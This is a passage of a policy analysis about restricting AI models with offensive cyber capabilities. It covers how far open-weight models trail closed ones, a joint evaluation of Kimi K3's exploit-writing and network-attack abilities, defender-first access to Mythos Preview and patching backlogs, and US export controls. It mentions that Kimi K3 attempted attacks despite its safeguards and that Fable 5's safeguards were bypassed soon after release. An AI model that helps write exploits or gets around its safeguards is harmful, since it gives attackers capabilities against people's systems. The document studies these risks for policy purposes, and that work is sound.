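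Other measurements cover later models or more general abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports on Epoch AI's cyber index, on which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was the best open-weight model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores, using results up to 3 December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Mozilla.

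| Source | Models | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open-weight models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models, September 2026 | General | 3 to 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
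| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | 177 days |

The lag on cyber tasks narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. The later figure for GLM-5.3 doesn't suggest that it kept narrowing, but doesn't show that the lag widened either, because the two organisations use different tests. Progress among the followers has also been uneven. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese AI model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics.

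These lags are much shorter than falling training costs would suggest. With f at 3, a developer that spends a tenth as much as the leader should trail by 2.1 years. Either costs now fall by much more than a factor of 3 each year, or the followers spend more than a tenth as much as the leader, or they have other ways to catch up, such as distillation.

The price of using a capability may fall faster than the price of training it. AISI put the cost at $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, on tasks that both models solved every time. A fall of that size every four months would make f about 15, and a tenfold increase in cost would then buy only ten months. V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, but that drop is too steep to treat as a trend. These are advertised prices from different companies, so part of the difference may come from different profit margins.

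A lag of four to seven months is also shorter than the average wait of just over a year that Commey assumed for sophisticated attackers. If attackers could use only open releases, and these always arrived with that lag, his substitution rate would be between 1.7 and 3 a year instead of 0.95. But defenders can download the same files, so open releases shorten their wait too.

These figures don't measure what restrictions achieve, because open-weight developers have less money and fewer chips and would probably trail somewhat even without restrictions. A restriction's effect is limited to the months it adds to that lag and any use of closed models it prevents in the meantime.

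### The Kimi K3 test

Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter AI model from Moonshot, became available as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI tested it jointly that month and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, while Moonshot was preparing to publish the weights. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

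The evaluators used ExploitBench to test whether Kimi K3 could write exploits. The benchmark contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. An AI model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It gets credit for each stage: reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, reading and writing memory at will, taking control of what the program does next, and running code of the attacker's choice. This last stage, called arbitrary code execution, can let an attacker take over the target.

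Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that GLM-5.2 also produced no full exploits. Kimi K3's higher score therefore came entirely from the earlier stages.

In runs limited to 100 million tokens each, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

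One success in ten attempts is a very uncertain estimate, because a true success rate of 1% or 40% could also produce it. But even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 10% per attempt, ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a run of this length on GLM-5.2 costs about $46. If Kimi K3 costs about the same, money would hardly limit the number of attempts. Detection might limit them, but The Last Ones has no defenders who react and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers also deliberately built a route through it.

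Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out two other limits of the comparison between Kimi K3 and the closed models. The evaluators switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 also restricted the evaluators to a selection of their tests. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

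Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. A weaker AI model that complies can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses, so the practical gap between the available services may be smaller than the measured gap.

### Why a short lag can hide a large difference

A lag in months doesn't measure the gap in capability, because a model that matches the last one released before a large jump has a short lag but may still be far less capable than the leading AI models. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks because it matched models released in February. But in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the April jumps.

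The same problem affects general rankings. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on an index from Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks. Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at only 93 days. An 18-point deficit and a three-month lag can both be right if the leading models have recently improved quickly.

CAISI estimates a single cyber score from results on many tasks, on a scale where 400 more points means ten times the odds of solving a task. Combining tasks this way hides further differences, because two models can get similar scores by being good at different things. One might solve nearly all the moderately difficult tasks and none of the hardest, and an attacker who needs a full browser exploit would get nothing useful from that model.

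Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a 32-step attack fails if any step fails, and that the steps are independent. An AI model that succeeds at 99% of steps will complete about 72% of attacks, while one that succeeds at 93% will complete only about 10%, even though the two would look almost equal on a test of individual steps. The best closed model and Kimi K3 had completion rates close to these on The Last Ones, respectively.

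Researchers can also calculate a lag only after the follower has caught up. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, neither it nor GLM-5.2 could write a full V8 exploit, so the lag on that task was unknown and still growing. If the usual lag of six or seven months held for the April jumps, comparable open-weight models would arrive in October or November 2026. GLM-5.3's position on Epoch's index doesn't show that any open-weight model can write such exploits, because a model can score higher on an index of many tasks without improving at that one.

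However, easier attacks can do more damage than the most demanding ones. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far have relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Attackers don't need a new browser exploit to take advantage of these weaknesses, and Kimi K3's completed run suggests that open-weight models can already help them. Restricting the best closed models may therefore protect well-maintained software for many months but add little protection for a neglected office network.

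### What could lengthen the delay

Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The US government has tightened the rules under which data centres elsewhere in Asia rent chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Anthropic and other US developers have also made their models harder to distil. If the lag grew from Mozilla's figure of three to six months to nine months, and these measures caused all the growth, they would have added three to six months to the lag. The estimate depends on distillation becoming substantially harder, which is uncertain. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, and that governments may need broader policies.

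Even a few extra months would matter to people repairing software. In Landolt and colleagues' game, a defender with Mythos Preview needs about 19 weeks to ship a patch and get it installed everywhere, which is slightly longer than a four-month lag but well within a seven-month one. This assumes that the defender gets the AI model on the day the lag begins and immediately starts on the right flaw. A volunteer who gets access three months later would miss the four-month deadline by months and the seven-month deadline by a couple of weeks.

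Governments have a similar problem with discoveries made using AI. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) argues that such discoveries will spread quickly to rivals, and that Washington needs institutions that can turn them into security capabilities before that happens. Sytsma would use the time gained from a restriction to protect the other things an attacker needs, such as the physical materials for a biological weapon, because these may still be scarce and controllable when the AI models no longer are.

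## Giving defenders access first

Defender-first access gives some defenders the model while the developer delays its release to everyone else. If the developer withheld it from everyone, defenders would have no better tools at the end of the delay than at the start. Giving defenders early access is probably the best use of a delay of a few months, but it works only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute.

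### The chance of finishing first

Commey's Proposition 5 gives the probability that they do. The selected defenders receive the model at time zero, but they have no protection until they finish deploying it, which happens at a constant rate μ. Sophisticated attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the developer releases the model to the public after τ years. The chance that defenders finish around time t while attackers still have nothing is proportional to μe^(−μt) · e^(−λt). Adding this up over the whole window gives

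μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction on the left is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the window never closed. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

| Defenders' rate per year (μ) | Attackers' rate per year (λ) | Window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 3 months | 0.42 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 0.70 |
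| 2.5 | 0.95 | No limit | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 4 | No limit | 0.11 |

The first three rows use Commey's baseline rates, at which defenders need just under five months on average and attackers just over a year. When a three-month window fails, it is usually because neither side has finished, which happens 42% of the time. Attackers finish first only 16% of the time. Extending the window beyond a year barely improves the defenders' chances. In the last two rows, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, so even an unlimited window would fail eight times out of nine.

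Faster deployment helps more than extra time. Doubling the three-month window raises the chance from 0.42 to 0.60, but doubling the defenders' speed instead raises it to 0.65. Commey therefore wants developers to tie early access to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of widely used open-source software, rather than to a date. The best window in his baseline simulation is 1.72 years, but he warns against treating that as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

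The formula describes one representative deployment. It leaves out fixes that don't work, differences in speed between defenders, and leaks from people with early access. Defenders fix many flaws one at a time, so 0.42 may be more useful as the share of flaws they can expect to fix in time.

### The older problem of disclosing software flaws

People who find software flaws have long faced a similar choice. If they publish immediately, attackers can use the flaw before the vendor fixes it, but if they wait, an attacker may discover it independently. Commey credits Arora, Telang and Xu with working out the delay that is best for society, and notes that his own model has the same structure. An attacker finding a substitute corresponds to one rediscovering the flaw, and the selected defenders' deployment corresponds to the vendor's patch.

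According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, if that is sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the patch.

A deadline to fix one flaw puts pressure on one vendor, who knows what needs fixing. But releasing an AI model makes all the flaws it can find easier to discover at once, including those nobody has found yet, so no single vendor can prepare for the release.

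Even the 90-day convention may not suit AI-assisted discovery. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, suggested that the notice period should depend on how many flaws the finder reports at once. Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, also thought that finders may have to write patches and test that they are reliable enough to distribute widely.

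### Who got Mythos Preview and what they found

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them, and Tech Brew adds the Pentagon. On 2 June, the company announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, once they met its security requirements. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

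Anthropic said the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 by 22 May. They judged 90.6% of the flaws they checked to be real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

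These figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders could check few of them at the time. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withheld the details and that almost none of the flaws had a patch. Anthropic's answer to the general concern is that publishing details before users have updated would put them at risk. It does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can later use the fingerprint to check that the company hasn't changed its account, but not to check that the flaw was important.

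Confidentiality terms also limited what partners could share at first, so a partner that found a flaw in someone else's product could have had trouble warning the people who needed to fix it. In May, Anthropic loosened the terms so that partners could tell other companies, governments and the public what they had found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

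### Why fixing fell behind

Patching has been much slower than discovery. The table gives Anthropic's running totals for open-source software. The November column comes from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, and a mailing-list post (Openwall, 2026) preserves the May figures for reports and patches.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
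| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. In May, Anthropic said that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include patched bugs, and by then maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs it had reported. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

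The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, 15 more than in September. The reason for the gap between 217 and 629 is unclear. Anthropic hadn't responded to a request for comment when Poireault (2026) reported VulnCheck's findings in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The ledger may be incomplete. VulnCheck searched other public records and attributed 442 entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard list of known software flaws, to Anthropic. Even on Anthropic's count, only about one in eight reported flaws has a patch.

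VulnCheck also knew of attackers exploiting only two of those 442 flaws, and took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. That doesn't follow, because the count would be low whether attackers had no interest in the flaws or the programme had got them fixed before attackers found them.

Some of the reports don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers, without the outside review it uses for the rest, and warns that these may include false positives. In October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan of their project and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had assessed 25 of 34 reports when VulnCheck wrote about them. He rejected 19 and classed the other six as low severity. Outside reviewers, by contrast, confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined. That figure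 includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it overstates how many reports lead to useful work.

These figures allow a rough check on Commey's deployment rate, μ. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them by November, more than five months later. If nearly all of those reports were genuine and Anthropic missed few patches, μ was no higher than about 1.1 a year. With attackers at the baseline rate, a one-year window would then succeed 47% of the time instead of 70%. False reports or missed patches would make the true rate higher. But the calculation counts a flaw as fixed when its patch comes out, so the time users take to install it would make the true rate lower.

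Companies that repair their own code can work much faster than open-source maintainers, who are usually volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The product used Opus 4.7, which was already generally available. A model that is better at finding bugs doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to fix them.

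If fixing bugs is the bottleneck, a developer could pay for fixes during the early-access window instead of giving the model to more people who will find bugs. Anthropic has partly done this. It partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that will help maintainers process reports, and in August it committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). However, credits pay for use of a model, and Anthropic describes a shortage of people.

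### Restricting features instead of the whole model

A developer can also release a model widely while reserving its most dangerous abilities for selected users. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had classed at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access and relax the safeguards through Daybreak, a programme for defenders that it had started in May with GPT-5.5.

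Anthropic had tried something similar in June with Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passed risky requests, including those about cybersecurity, to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon reported a way around these safeguards three days after the release, prompting a US order that led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

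This approach lets ordinary users use a new model without waiting for defenders to finish patching. But the defenders' head start then depends on the safeguards as well as on who gets early access. A single reliable way to bypass the safeguards would give the capability to anyone with an account, which in Commey's formula has the same effect as releasing the model early.

Since August, Anthropic has also let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan code without giving them direct access to the model. They see what the model finds but can't give it other tasks. This could bring in many more defenders at less risk, although someone might still submit code that other people depend on and keep the results to themselves.

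### Organisations and countries left out

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing included roughly 200 organisations by June, or one in a thousand of those who will need the tools if the total is 200,000. Foreign governments also had to wait for permission, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating its terms of access in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

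People can benefit from a model without having access to it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers' patch protects anyone who installs it, in any country. Choosing partners whose code many others use is therefore a sensible way to ration access.

Early access does much less for a hospital with software of its own, or for a firm whose suppliers aren't partners. It can also leave organizations that are slow to update worse off. Lohn warned that AI lets attackers work backwards from a patch more quickly to find the flaw it fixes, then attack systems that don't have the patch yet. Some systems are hard to restart, and others might crash after an update, so their operators have good reasons to wait. He thinks an early lead in writing patches could therefore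 give adversaries many ways into unpatched systems.

A programme can reduce this risk by helping operators install patches, or by recommending defences that don't depend on any single patch, such as multi-factor authentication. Anthropic recommends both, but most of what it has reported so far is about finding vulnerabilities.

### Power over the guest list

The Stimson Center, a US think tank, objects that selective release concentrates control over AI in a few companies and government agencies. It also argues that effort spent keeping bad actors out would do more good if spent on patching and resilience. This second objection is weaker against defender-first access than against other restrictions, because early access is meant to help defenders patch. The center concedes that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right, but worries that less scrupulous companies will follow the precedent.

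According to Commey, a company might restrict its model for too long because controlled access protects its subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent, whether or not the delay helps defenders. The Decoder notes that Anthropic sells a product that protects customers against the kind of attack its models make possible. These incentives don't show that the company restricted Mythos Preview for profit, but they are a good reason not to let the developer alone decide when to end the restriction. Publishing the milestones in advance would let outsiders judge whether defenders still needed the time.

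Which defenders are selected also matters more when other models can't match the restricted one. Schneier disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and Anthropic accepts that many publicly available models can find large numbers of them. Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench suggests that its advantage is clearer in writing working exploits. If other models are nearly as good at finding flaws, excluded defenders lose less, but attackers also have less reason to wait.

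### A more attractive target for theft

Withholding a model can give a foreign state more reason to steal it. Lohn testified that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently, partly because anyone could try the leading models. Nobody outside the programme can test Mythos, so a government that wants to know what the model can do has to steal it. AI developers also hold a backlog of thousands of unfixed flaws, which a thief could use without running the model.

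Lohn nevertheless supports early access for defenders and mentions Project Glasswing. Stealing a model is difficult and may fail, but the same state could simply download published weights. He mainly argues for better security at the developers, which he thinks the US government should require by law, and for fixing or reporting flaws quickly so that the backlog stays small. By November, Anthropic had listed nearly 38,000 possible flaws and had reported about 5,000.

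The partners are targets too. Suppose each one has a 0.5% chance per year (an invented figure) of a breach that gives attackers the model's capabilities or an equally useful set of findings. Fifty partners would add 0.25 a year to the attackers' rate, and 200 would add 1. At Commey's other baseline values, the chance that defenders finish first within a year would fall from 0.70 to 0.66 with 50 partners and to 0.56 with 200. A larger group can protect more software, but only if the developer is as careful about the newcomers' security as it was about the first group's.

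## Chips, weights and code: what export controls can hold

Export controls work best on things that are hard to copy and that only a few companies can make, such as AI chips. Model weights are easy to copy. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up four bits, the model fits on an ordinary hard drive at about 1.4 terabytes and takes about three hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for running it would cost nearly $2 million at an assumed $30,000 each, and companies have to manufacture, sell and ship them.

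### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and colleagues sum up the case for controlling chips in four properties: computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Concentration matters because other firms can't quickly replace a supplier that refuses to sell.

Weights have some of these properties until the developer publishes them, and then lose nearly all of them.

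| Property | Advanced AI chips | Weights the developer keeps private | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large clusters stand out | The leading developers are known, but a thief can copy a file without removing it | People can copy them privately |
| Excludable | Sellers can refuse to ship | The developer can guard the file | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Quantifiable | Officials can count chips | The developer can keep a record of its copies | Download counts miss copies that people pass on |
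| Concentrated supply | A few manufacturers | A few developers | Anyone with a copy can supply another |

Even for chips, these properties mostly help when quantities are large. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and using chip-based controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. They also recommend that governments periodically revisit the list of controlled hardware, because a limit that covers only the best chips one year may cover ordinary ones a few years later.

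### US chip controls since October 2022

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. It has since changed the rules many times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence requirements for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | New performance limits, covering chips that had fitted under the old ones |
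| December 2024 | 140 more companies on the Entity List, and controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide controls on chips and some model weights |
| April 2025 | Ban on sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China |
| November 2026 | Limits on chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers |

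The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods and technology. High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it running. Allen and Goldston (2025) note in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that the December 2024 rules also widened the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US control to goods made abroad with US technology. Without this rule, US law would have little control over a chip made in Taiwan and sold from there to China.

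Chip makers can design chips to stay within performance limits. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia, the leading supplier, slowed the links and legally sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China for about a year, until the 2023 rule closed the gap. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but plenty of memory bandwidth, making it better suited to running models than to training them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is highly critical of the controls, describes the H20 ban as an attempt to close the last gap in the hardware controls, because reasoning models and agents need a lot of computing power to run.

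### H20 and H200 sales

The ban on the H20 lasted only a few months. In the summer of 2025, the US government agreed to license sales again in exchange for 15% of the revenue. That December, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, put this into a rule in January 2026. According to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026), BIS stopped refusing licences for the H200 and similar chips by default and began reviewing each application. Exports to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use. Buyers had to follow screening procedures, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States, where they incurred a 25% tariff on arrival. How strict these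 reviews are depends on the people who carry them out. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* (The Information) cites three unnamed people who said the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

China then limited the imports itself. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each company was understood to have a US license for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The US had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each by November, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Another 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants its companies to use domestic processors,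 had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's Hopper generation to China, although US policy still allowed H200 sales under licence. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of the Hopper chips there in the previous quarter, and gave no reason for stopping. Washington never allowed sales of the newer Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

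### Effects on Chinese computing power

There is reasonable evidence that the controls have limited Chinese developers' computing power, but no good estimate of how much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have had this effect, even though it argues that they will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* relays a TechCrunch report that the leading Chinese laboratories had gained access to banned Blackwell chips in other countries, which they would have had little reason to do if they had enough computing power at home.

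China's share of the world's GPU cluster performance, about 15% in the figures Gomes cites, is harder to interpret. US cloud companies spend far more on data centres and would probably have a large lead even without controls. China's own import limits have also kept out H200s that Washington was willing to license, so US controls alone don't explain a shortage of those chips. But the controls may have contributed to those limits by giving Beijing a reason to avoid depending on US suppliers. Sastry and colleagues include this kind of decoupling among the risks of controlling chips.

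Some chips have also reached China illegally. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, about half the number that several Chinese companies each later received legally. One case can't show how much smuggling there is, but Chatham House says it is reportedly widespread and appears to be growing.

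The legal route through foreign data centres may have been much larger. Chinese companies could rent chips in another country without importing any, until a US rule of 16 November 2026 aimed to stop shipments of advanced chips to foreign data centres that would serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Even the lower figure is more than four times the annual rate of licensed Hopper sales to China in the last quarter before Nvidia stopped them. The estimate covers lost sales, not how much computing Chinese companies were renting. But if it is even roughly right, permitting remote access left a larger gap in the controls than the smuggling that prosecutors have found so far.

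The November rule requires large data centres to certify that they don't serve Chinese customers. Its effect will depend on whether anyone can check those certifications. Congress has separately considered a bill that would make companies verify where their chips are.

### Two readings of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, about four months after OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model. Many people took this as proof that export controls had failed. DeepSeek had reported that training V3, the model underneath R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, which would cost less than $6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Chatham House credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data, and sees it as a rational response to a policy that had misunderstood the technology. The Cairo Review also treats DeepSeek's models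 as evidence that Chinese companies can build advanced AI despite the controls.

The other reading is that R1 tested the controls before they had taken full effect. The H800 was legal to sell in China until October 2023, and DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's earlier A100 chips before the first controls. The $6 million also excludes the cost of earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek pointed out. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been an obstacle and that his problem was the ban on advanced chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later argued that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. Liang's remark is more persuasive than Clark's because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls.

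Efficiency doesn't remove the advantage of having more chips. DeepSeek published many of its methods, and US developers could apply them to larger clusters. Pilz and colleagues describe this as the performance effect, in which a more efficient algorithm also helps the developer that spends the most.

Later results don't fully support either the view that chips no longer mattered or the view that Chinese developers were relying on old stockpiles. On the first view, they should have caught up by 2026, and on the second, they should have fallen steadily further behind as the chips aged. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, and in July judged GLM-5.2 comparable to a US model released about six months earlier. The gap persisted but stayed short, perhaps partly because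 Chinese developers were still using US chips abroad.

The two readings also depend on different standards for success. Controls meant to keep China from leading in AI can succeed as long as Chinese developers stay six months behind. Controls meant to keep a dangerous capability from criminals have much less time to work, because once DeepSeek or Zhipu publishes a model with that capability, criminals anywhere can download it.

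### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to control weights as well as chips in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries faced quotas, and China and other states under US arms embargoes remained largely excluded. Companies could also apply for authorisation to build data centres abroad if they met strict security standards.

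The controls on weights required a licence to export closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. A new product rule extended this requirement to weights trained abroad on chips made with US technology. The United States could therefore claim authority over a model that a foreign company had trained in a foreign data centre.

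The rule left out every model with published weights. US export law generally doesn't control published information, and BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time. The rule also exempted closed models above the threshold if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

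This second exemption is based on marginal risk, since restricting a model's weights achieves little when better ones are free to download. It would also have made each control temporary. If officials had judged power by performance, and open-weight models trailed controlled ones by six months, a newly controlled model would have become exempt after about six months.

The threshold would have excluded R1 even without the exemption for published weights. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters active at each step times the number of training tokens. For V3 this gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The reasoning training that turned V3 into R1 added comparatively little.

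Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule before then. Gomes dates Commerce's notice that it would not enforce the rule to 13 May. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that BIS still planned to rescind the rule formally by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, so the control on weights stayed in the regulations long after the government had stopped using it. Nobody can say how well the control would have worked, because it was never in force long enough to be tested.

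### The encryption controls of the 1990s

In its last major attempt to stop software from spreading, the US government restricted exports of encryption. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a State Department licence to export it. Software companies could usually sell abroad only versions with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French student took about eight days to find the key to a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser, using idle computers at his research institute.

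People who wanted strong encryption could already get it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. Books were exempt from the controls, so MIT Press printed PGP's source code, and volunteers overseas later rebuilt a newer version by scanning its code from printed pages. US courts began to treat source code as speech protected by the First Amendment. In 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

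The controls still kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products while they lasted, because companies didn't want to maintain one version for Americans and another for everyone else. A careful criminal could install PGP, but most people used whatever came with their browser. The controls therefore did more to keep strong encryption from ordinary users than from the people whose messages intelligence agencies most wanted to read.

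The export controls on encryption were also still making people less secure fifteen years after the government relaxed them. Many servers had kept supporting the weak export versions for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

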